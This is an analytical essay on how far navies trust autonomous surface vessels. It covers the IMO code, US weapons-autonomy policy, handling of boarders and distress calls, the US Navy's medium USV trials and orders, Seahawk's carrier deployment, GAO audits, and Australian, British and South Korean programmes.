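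Under the code, the master always has overall responsibility for the ship, even when not aboard. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* adds that the people managing the ship, aboard or ashore, should be able to understand what its systems report, and to check and override the systems' decisions.

Friedman (2026) points out in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the code doesn't apply to warships. She worked from an advanced draft because the final text wasn't yet public. The draft defines an autonomous ship as one whose systems can operate without human help, but it also requires human oversight and control. Friedman finds this contradictory and doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

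The contradiction would be sharper for a navy, because nobody could override a ship that continued its mission while out of contact. A navy could adopt the code's rule that a named master is always responsible, but it couldn't promise that the master would always be able to intervene. The code may still influence naval practice, because merchant crews and courts will come to expect what it requires.

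### Deciding to steer and deciding to fire

Most of these rules concern where the ship goes. A navy can let software steer without also letting it fire. A primer from the Kingston Consortium on International Security (KCIS, 2025) distinguishes autonomy in navigating and identifying objects from autonomy in using a lethal payload. Steve Prest, a former Royal Navy officer, proposes a similar division of a ship's decisions. Prest thinks the main design problem is settling who or what makes each decision, and in what circumstances. The computer might start with the decisions made by the coxswain, who steers the boat.

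Directive 3000.09 sets Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapons. The department reissued it in January 2023 and may have amended it since. The 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include some supervised systems that defend unmanned vessels. If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its communications link, it must not choose new targets by itself.

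Officials often describe the policy as stricter than this. Osborn, a defense writer who has worked at the Pentagon, quotes an Army colonel who worked on defenses against drones and who said in 2021 that policy required "a human within the decision cycle at some point" to authorize an engagement. That wording could cover an officer who picks out a particular ship as the target, or one who switches on a defensive system in the morning and lets it fire at whatever approaches.

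The Navy made a firmer commitment for its planned Large USV. According to a 2023 Congressional Research Service report that Osborn cites, the ship's payloads would be "incapable of activation" without an operator off the ship. The ship also would not be able to carry out the whole sequence from detecting a target to attacking it by itself. Operators could observe or control the ship almost continuously, or let it run autonomously and respond when it prompted them.

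It isn't clear whether this commitment covers the ships the Navy is buying now. The Large USV no longer exists as a separate program. The 2025 request for designs, as reprinted by the Congressional Research Service, specifies a control station ashore or on another vessel but contains no rule about firing.

Firing a long-range missile may be easier to control remotely than steering the ship. The order is a short message, and a ship that must not transmit can still receive it. A destroyer captain who launches a Tomahawk at a target hundreds of miles away can't see the target either. Whitehead and Waldo note that Navy ships can already fire using data from another ship's sensors.

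If the missiles need a remote order to launch, an enemy can stop the ship from firing them by jamming the signal. A commander might therefore want to authorize an attack in advance, for example on a fixed target at a set time. A person would still have made the decision, but with the signal jammed, he couldn't cancel the attack if a hospital ship moored next to the target an hour later.

Self-defense leaves even less time. A missile flying just above the waves at 600 knots, first detected 14 nautical miles away, arrives in about 84 seconds. A remote operator could approve a defensive shot in that time only if he was already watching and the link was working. The Navy could let software defend the ship under supervision or accept the risk of losing it, which is easier when nobody is aboard.

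### Radio challenges, boarders and distress calls

Taylor's *The Coming Ghost Fleet* quotes Brad Martin, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, as saying "you might feel better having a person there" for boardings, diplomatic incidents and situations where the rules of engagement are unclear. Martin thought making it easier to intervene remotely could reduce the risk, though he didn't consider human control infallible either.

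If a foreign patrol ship radios a USV near a disputed island and asks what it is doing, software could broadcast a recorded message stating the USV's nationality and its right to be there. That would answer the first question but perhaps not a follow-up. A remote supervisor with a working link could reply properly. If the USV is under orders not to transmit, it can't reply at all, and the patrol ship's captain may take the silence as hostile. In territorial waters, silence can also have legal consequences, because a coastal state may order a warship to leave if it breaks the rules on passage and ignores a request to comply.

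The patrol ship could also use the traffic rules against the USV. By repeatedly approaching from starboard, it could make the USV give way and gradually push it off course. An officer would soon recognize the tactic and might slow down, call his superiors or protest by radio, whereas software that treated each approach as a new encounter would keep giving way.

Remote control can help calm a confrontation because it lets a government pull a vessel back. An analysis published by the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC) distinguishes such vessels from ones that nobody can recall, which would suit a government that wanted to run a blockade and dare the other side to shoot first. If a USV continues its mission after jamming cuts its link, nobody can recall it until the link returns, even if nobody intended a dare. According to the same analysis, governments may send unmanned ships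 closer to an opponent because the risk seems lower, and the opponent may take this as preparation for an attack.

If people try to board the ship, someone has to decide quickly whether to speed away, erase its secret data, call for help or use force. The ship's legal status might not deter the boarders. When a Chinese navy crew took an American underwater glider from the South China Sea in 2016, the Pentagon protested that the glider had sovereign immunity, and China kept it for five days. Force is harder to justify with no crew aboard, because a remote officer can't argue that he fired to save his sailors. He would be killing people to save equipment, and might start a larger fight. In most peacetime cases he would probably do better to let the ship go and leave its recovery to diplomats.

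The duty to answer distress calls is clear, but an unmanned ship could give only limited help. The Law of the Sea Convention requires states to make their ships' masters help people in danger at sea, as far as they can without serious danger to their own ship, crew or passengers. An unmanned ship could relay the call, go to the position, shine a light and perhaps release a life raft, but it couldn't pull an exhausted swimmer out of the water or treat him for hypothermia. Survivors who managed to climb aboard a ship like Defiant would find no cabin and presumably no drinking water.

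Someone still has to decide whether to divert the ship to answer a distress call. Going to help may reveal its position, and the call could be a trick to capture it. A supervisor with a working link can weigh these risks much as a captain would, and ask other vessels whether they are closer. If the link is down, the ship has to follow an instruction an officer gave it before it sailed. The officer might reasonably tell it to relay every distress call in peacetime, even if that breaks radio silence, and would then be responsible for that choice if a call turned out to be false.

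## Do navies' plans and deployments show trust in autonomy?

US Navy officials have spoken confidently about autonomy since at least 2019, but they have changed their minds several times about whether autonomous ships should carry people. The ships a navy buys and where it sends them are better evidence of trust than what its officials say in interviews. Even a purchase is imperfect evidence, because a navy may buy a ship it doesn't fully trust if it needs the ship urgently and is willing to risk losing it.

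### Crews "in the near term"

Around January 2019, Rear Admiral Ron Boxall, then the Navy's director of surface warfare, expected large and medium USVs to have crews at first. "I expect it won't be immediately unmanned", he said in C4ISRNET. The Navy would initially design the ships for people, then might move toward fully unmanned ships once the technology and its understanding of how to use them had matured. Boxall also wanted to build trust with the Coast Guard, which enforces the navigation rules in US waters, so the early crews would have served partly to reassure people outside the Navy. He still didn't think the ships "should be hard to do".

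In the same month, Sea Hunter sailed to Hawaii and back without a crew, though with an escort nearby. The Navy was already trying uncrewed operation on its smallest ship while Boxall was postponing it for the rest.

By September 2019 the Navy was defending a plan to buy more than a dozen medium and large USVs within a few years, with $2.7 billion for the large ones. Rear Admiral Moton, who was in charge of building them, told USNI News that critics underestimated how much work the Pentagon and industry had already done. He said automating the machinery on the Overlord ships "is not rocket science", and that much of the work on following the COLREGs was also done.

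In the same interview, however, Moton said that the Navy had slightly lowered its requirement for autonomous operation at sea after industry told it what was possible. He expected the first ships to work alongside battle groups. "We are not at the stage of alone and unafraid", he said. He was confident about building more prototypes and starting production, which is a much smaller claim than saying that a ship could operate unattended for months.

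Moton's schedule proved optimistic. The Navy expected to buy its first Large USV in fiscal year 2021, but it ended the Large USV as a separate program in 2025, before production began. It expected to start producing medium USVs in 2023 but didn't order the first batch until September 2026.

In January 2021 Captain Small described a policy of almost no crew. Seapower reports that both classes would be able to carry people for limited purposes but not for the ships' primary functions, and that the medium ship would be "essentially unmanned".

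The Navy's forecast for the larger ships was more cautious. By 2024 at the latest, it expected them to sail with small crews for several years, according to the title of USNI News' *Navy: Large USV Will Require Small Crews for the Next Several Years*. This matched its practice on the 2023 Pacific voyages, when Ranger and Mariner had a master mariner on the bridge day and night.

The Navy then dropped the large class, the one that needed crews, to get ships faster. Defense Daily's *Navy Surface Warfare Director Confirms Merging Medium And Large USV* quotes the director as saying that the future fleet "need not include large and/or exquisite, uncrewed platforms". The Navy kept the medium class, which by 2021 it planned to run essentially unmanned, so its stated crewing policy changed less than the word "merger" suggests.

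The change in size was greater. Two of the new medium designs are 180 and 190 feet long, almost as long as the 194-foot Ranger. The Navy now plans uncrewed ships about as long as the ones it kept people aboard in 2023.

### Buying without another Navy prototype

In April 2026, Rebecca Gassler and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque testified that the Navy would stop paying for prototypes and buy from companies that had built ships of their own. Gassler runs the office that buys the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems, and Trinque holds Boxall's old post. Gassler's office had concluded that industry's investment and the maturity of the technology were "sufficient to proceed directly to a competitive marketplace". The two officials gave three reasons for the change: the fleet needed ships sooner than ordinary prototyping could deliver them, market research had found commercial designs that would need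 little government development, and the Navy wanted more flexible ways to buy, including hiring ships that a contractor owns and runs.

Only the second reason is about whether the ships work. The other two, urgency and contracts, would apply to any equipment the fleet wanted quickly. The testimony also cites "years of valuable testing" with the Overlord ships and Sea Hunter, but it gives no failure rate from those years and doesn't state what level of reliability the Navy now considers good enough.

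The two officials also said the Navy would keep crewed ships for some work. They paired the new USVs with a planned small frigate, the FF(X), which would take "the missions that require a manned ship" while the USVs faced more risk. They didn't list those missions. The division suggests that the Navy plans to send people where it thinks it needs them, and has stopped asking when one ship could do everything without a crew.

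A navy that accepts more risk can more easily buy unmanned ships before it fully trusts them. If a commander can accept losing a ship, its software doesn't have to be as reliable as a destroyer's crew, at least when only the ship is at stake. But a collision could also endanger people on other vessels, such as ferry passengers, who have not accepted any extra risk.

Having companies pay for their own prototypes protects the Navy's money more than it protects other ships. That financial protection ended with the September order, which committed about $1.2 billion to ships that nobody had yet delivered. The plans go much further, with a target of 36 ships in fiscal year 2026 and another 47 between 2027 and 2031, according to *All About the Navy's MUSV* (Collins, 2026).

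### What the trials tested

The published terms mostly cover speed, range and load. *Navy Advances 7 Medium USV Concepts to Prototype Evaluation Phase* (Jamison, 2026) reports that a ship had to be able to travel 2,500 nautical miles autonomously at 25 knots in sea state 4 (moderate waves of up to about 8 feet, or 2.5 meters). It had to do this while carrying up to 25 metric tons of payload, with room for at least two 40-foot containers. A company that met the requirements would receive $15 million and become eligible for orders.

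The Navy chose designs from seven companies out of roughly two dozen contenders, and trials began in June 2026. (In October a court ordered it to reconsider one of those it had left out, Saildrone, but did not delay the others.)

At 25 knots, 2,500 miles takes 100 hours, or a little over four days. That is much shorter than the 30 days for which Congress wants the engines to run untouched before the Navy accepts a ship, and the older prototypes might have managed it without intervention. The table shows the chance of getting through 100 hours without one, taking at face value the rates that Captain Searles gave for the 2023–24 Pacific voyages and assuming that interventions came at random.

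| Kind of intervention | Pacific rate | Chance of none in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Every 17 days | 78% |
| Autonomy, in good weather | Every 12 days | 71% |
| Autonomy, in all weather | Every 4 days | 35% |
| Any cause | Every 28 hours | 3% |

The test's difficulty therefore depends on what the Navy counted as a failure. A ship no better than Ranger had a fair chance of passing if a person could reload an encryption key or change the speed without failing the test, but passing would be impressive if nobody could intervene at all for 100 hours. The Navy has not published the rule it used or the number of interventions on any of the ships.

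Seven voyages without an intervention would total 700 hours, and pooling those hours treats the ships as identical. Even then, by the rule of three, 700 hours is too little to rule out an average of one intervention every ten days.

The trials tested navigation as well as range and payload. ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms* reports that the Navy assessed how well each ship perceived its surroundings, whether it could navigate autonomously under the COLREGs, and whether it could complete a long mission, "among other capabilities". But at the Pacific rate, a 2,500-mile voyage would bring only about ten encounters, and software no better than the prototypes' would handle all ten without a mistake nearly half the time. The Navy may have staged more encounters to make up for this.

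The sea state is probably the most useful part of the terms. The 2023 prototypes had much of their trouble in rough water and rain, when their sensors reported false contacts. A ship that ran for four days in 8-foot waves without turning to avoid false contacts would have improved on the prototypes where they were weakest. A summer trial could show this only if the ships met waves that high, and the company can't control the weather.

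None of the published accounts mentions docking, anchoring or refueling, which the Navy reserved for people in 2021, though "other capabilities" may include some of them. Every ship had to leave a pier and return to one, but the accounts don't report who was steering at the time. They also don't report whether anyone was aboard during the long mission, which is the simplest measure of how far the Navy and the builders trusted the ships.

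Nearly all the companies seem to have passed. Three of them, Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries (HII) and Saronic, won orders for ten ships each. ExecutiveGov reports that Leidos, PacMar and Sea Machines also completed their projects, and *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) adds Birdon, which would mean all seven passed. Such a high pass rate could mean that the technology is mature or that the test was easy, and nobody outside the program can tell which without knowing the pass mark.

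The choice of winners is weak evidence that the software wasn't the US Navy's main worry. Defense Daily's *Navy Awards Contracts To Three MUSV Phase One Trials Winners* says the Navy chose them for the best mix of autonomy, performance, design, production schedule and cost. Leidos claims 14,000 hours of safe autonomous operation but didn't win an order. Saronic had an order by the end of September, although its 180-foot Marauder had entered the water for trials only in June, according to Collins. If the software had been the main worry, the Navy would presumably have given more weight to the longer record. The Navy has said that autonomy counted but not how much, so it may have found the newer software just as good, or it may have cared more about price and delivery.

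### Seahawk and the Theodore Roosevelt

Taking a USV on an operational deployment is a stronger sign of trust than buying one, since a breakdown would interfere with a mission. The Navy did so in autumn 2026, when a USV sailed with the carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. According to The Maritime Executive, this was the first time an unmanned vessel too big to stow on another ship had accompanied a deployed carrier group.

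The vessel was almost certainly Seahawk. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, called it only a "large-size unmanned surface vessel" in the remarks that the press quoted from an Army conference on October 14. *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, attributes the name to an unnamed person familiar with the ship, but Leidos had already named Seahawk in a statement on September 8. Bloomberg reports that the carrier left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive gives the date as October 8.

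According to OKDIARIO's *Primera vez, según Leidos*, the Navy had by then officially moved Seahawk from experimental status to the operational fleet, at a ceremony on April 14, 2026.

Seahawk's role with the carrier is unclear because the Navy has not disclosed what equipment the ship now carries. When Leidos delivered it in 2021, it was unarmed and had surveillance equipment and a sonar for tracking submarines. Cao invited his audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but Leidos doesn't claim that the ship carries weapons. Searching for submarines ahead of the carrier would suit it well, but that is a guess based on its history.

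According to ExecutiveBiz's summary of the Leidos statement, Seahawk can avoid collisions, steer around restricted areas and switch to another communications path if the main one fails, all by itself. In testing, it also followed its waypoints without GPS, then picked up the signal again while staying on course. That would be valuable in a region where an enemy jams GPS. How valuable depends on how long the signal was missing, which the summary doesn't include, because navigation errors can build up over time, as Royal Majesty's did over more than a day.

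There is no published account of whether anyone is aboard. People seem to need to board at least for refueling, since the Navy had to put people on Seahawk to refuel it in September. The ship could cover the roughly 11,000 nautical miles from San Diego to the Persian Gulf with one refueling at about 12 knots, but would need about three at 20 knots. The usual route also goes through the Strait of Malacca, one of the busiest in the world, and the Navy has always had people steer its larger prototypes in much less crowded waters. Someone may well have boarded for the strait, or steered from one of the escorts.

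It is also unclear how much practice the Roosevelt's crew had with Seahawk. Bloomberg reports, citing Leidos, that they operated it during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise. But according to ExecutiveBiz's summary of the company's statement, Sea Hunter was the only medium USV in that exercise. One of these accounts must be wrong. If Bloomberg only confused the exercise with other training, the crew had still practiced with Seahawk elsewhere.

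A carrier group is in some ways a good place for a ship with nobody aboard, because it has fuel, helicopters, engineers and several ships that could take over control. Moton said in 2019 that the Navy would begin this way, with battle groups and not "alone and unafraid". The deployment shows that the Navy trusts Seahawk enough to take it along where help is close. Sending the ship across the Pacific by itself, with orders to keep its radio silent, would take more trust.

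### Do operators' lessons reach the buyers?

Boxall set two conditions for removing the crew. The technology had to be mature, and the Navy had to understand how it would use the ships. Gassler and Trinque declared the first condition largely met. Knowledge of how to use the ships comes mostly from the sailors who operate them, and it helps only if it reaches the people who write the requirements and sign the contracts.

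Richards argues in *Prototype Warfare* (November 2026) that a prototype should show whether industry can build what the Navy asked for, and should let sailors find out whether the Navy asked for the right thing. He calls the first evaluation and the second experimentation, and thinks experimentation "deserves far greater institutional weight than it currently receives". A 2,500-mile voyage proves that a ship has endurance, but only repeated work with destroyers and supply ships can teach a commander how to use it when communications get worse.

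His example comes from Replicator, a Pentagon program to field large numbers of cheap drones quickly. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that forces using the drones had found applications that the engineers hadn't considered. The same could happen with large USVs, or sailors could find that a use which looked good on paper is more trouble than it is worth. (Richards describes the marketplace trials as still under way, although the Navy had announced the winners in September.)

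The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found weak links of this kind in how the Navy plans operational tests, in which sailors use a new ship in realistic conditions. Each program has a team that plans its tests. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026), from January, found that Navy policy doesn't ensure that organizations representing the fleet consistently take part. GAO recommended that the Navy fix this, but the Navy disagreed with the recommendation.

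GAO based its conclusion about Navy ships in general on the test plans of nine shipbuilding programs, and that conclusion doesn't show that anyone left sailors out of the USV trials. But GAO's warning about timing does seem to apply. It criticizes the Columbia-class submarine program because more than half of the submarines will be on contract by the time the first finishes its initial operational tests. The Navy ordered 30 of the new USVs before it had received one. The comparison is a little unfair because the Navy had the builders' prototypes to try, but GAO's general point was that sailors may end up learning a ship's limits on deployment.

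The January report also describes how, since 2006, the Navy has used a large ship, the former destroyer Paul F. Foster, as a remotely controlled test ship for defenses against missiles. It runs the ship with nobody aboard because some of the tests would be too dangerous for a crew. The Navy takes people off when staying aboard is clearly riskier than leaving. Running the ship this way required no trust in autonomous navigation, though, because a person still controlled it.

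For its June audit, *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), GAO interviewed over 200 officials and visited the squadrons and centers most involved in testing. It found that turnover among senior leaders and shifting priorities had held the Navy back for over a decade, and that nobody had formally settled who was responsible for what, which caused confusion. The Navy had also fixed the requirements for the Large USV early, so the design couldn't change as the Navy learned. GAO recommended developing such systems iteratively, using feedback from users.

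The June report is a public version of a classified one from March 2025, so its findings predate the Navy's reorganization. The Maritime Executive's *GAO: U.S. Navy's Unmanned Systems Programs Needed Restructuring* reports that Gassler's new office took over about 200 projects from 25 program offices in late 2025. The audit is therefore good evidence of why the Large USV program stalled, but weaker evidence about the marketplace. GAO also didn't measure whether officers trusted the ships.

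Experience with these ships now appears to be spreading further within the Navy. ExecutiveGov reports that a new center for robotic and autonomous systems will develop tactics and training for the 30 ships and work with the office responsible for fielding them. Collins names Captain Jeremiah Daley as the Navy's deputy assistant secretary for robotic autonomous systems. He commanded the division that took the four prototypes across the Pacific in 2023, so at least one senior official knows what the ships did in a typhoon season. However, relying on one officer to pass on that experience is risky because officers move on.

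The marketplace may also make some of the older lessons less useful. Much of what the Navy's operators know about autonomy at sea comes from Leidos's ships, and Leidos won none of the September orders. HII, for one, will use its own Odyssey software. Lessons about antennas, fuel and keeping station should carry over, but a sailor who has learned when Seahawk's software tends to make mistakes will have to start again with HII's. Buyers also can't assume that a fault fixed in one is absent from the other.

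### Australia, Britain and South Korea

Australia's 2024 review of its surface fleet called for six Large Optionally Crewed Surface Vessels with 32 missile cells each, compared with the four that the US Navy is likely to put on a medium USV. The Royal Australian Navy plans to crew the ships, although they could sail without people when required. It had not ordered any by late 2025, when the shipbuilder Austal proposed its own design.

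The missiles alone are reason enough for a crew, so Australia's plan to put people aboard doesn't necessarily show distrust of autonomy. At very roughly $2 million to $4 million a missile, a full load would cost between $64 million and $128 million, well above the average price of one of the new American ships without missiles. A navy with six such ships can't treat them as expendable. It would want someone aboard to repair a generator or keep boarders off, even if it fully trusted the ships to steer themselves.

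The US Navy has given up the large missile ship, and the Australian navy plans to keep a crew aboard its own, so for now neither is pursuing a large missile ship with nobody on it.

Britain is at an earlier stage. The Type 92, an uncrewed ship to help hunt submarines, is still a proposal, and the Royal Navy has no such ship at sea whose crewing could show how far it trusts one. *Prototype Warfare in the Maritime Domain*, from the London defense research institute RUSI, argues that the Royal Navy should put new systems into service early, keep changing them, and standardize those that prove useful. Richards recommends a similar approach for the Americans. Under that approach, the navy would learn from the first ships how many people they need, so fixing the number in the specification would be premature.

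South Korea's role has so far been mostly industrial. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a trial off Long Beach, California, in the autumn of 2026. HD Hyundai, a Korean shipbuilder, and Anduril, an American defense company, installed their software on a 368-ton former US Navy support vessel. The companies said that over about three and a half hours the vessel navigated autonomously, adapted to mission changes, worked with other vessels and responded to system failures. Shore stations monitored the trial in real time.

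The response to failures is the most interesting item on that list, because many demonstrations leave it out. The companies didn't say which systems failed or whether they had staged the failures, though they surely had. They reported no docking or refueling, and they didn't say whether anyone was aboard. An HD Hyundai executive called the vessel "uncrewed", but vessels described that way have often carried a small crew.

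The demonstration showed that two companies' software could work together on a real ship, but 3.5 hours was far too short to show reliability. If the ship had no collision in that time, the rule of three excludes only a collision rate above one every 70 minutes. The South Korean Navy and the country's arms-buying agency took part, which indicates interest, but neither has announced as a result that a Korean warship will sail without a crew. HD Hyundai and Anduril are building a new vessel together at Ulsan. They expected to begin its sea trials off the United States as early as November 2026.
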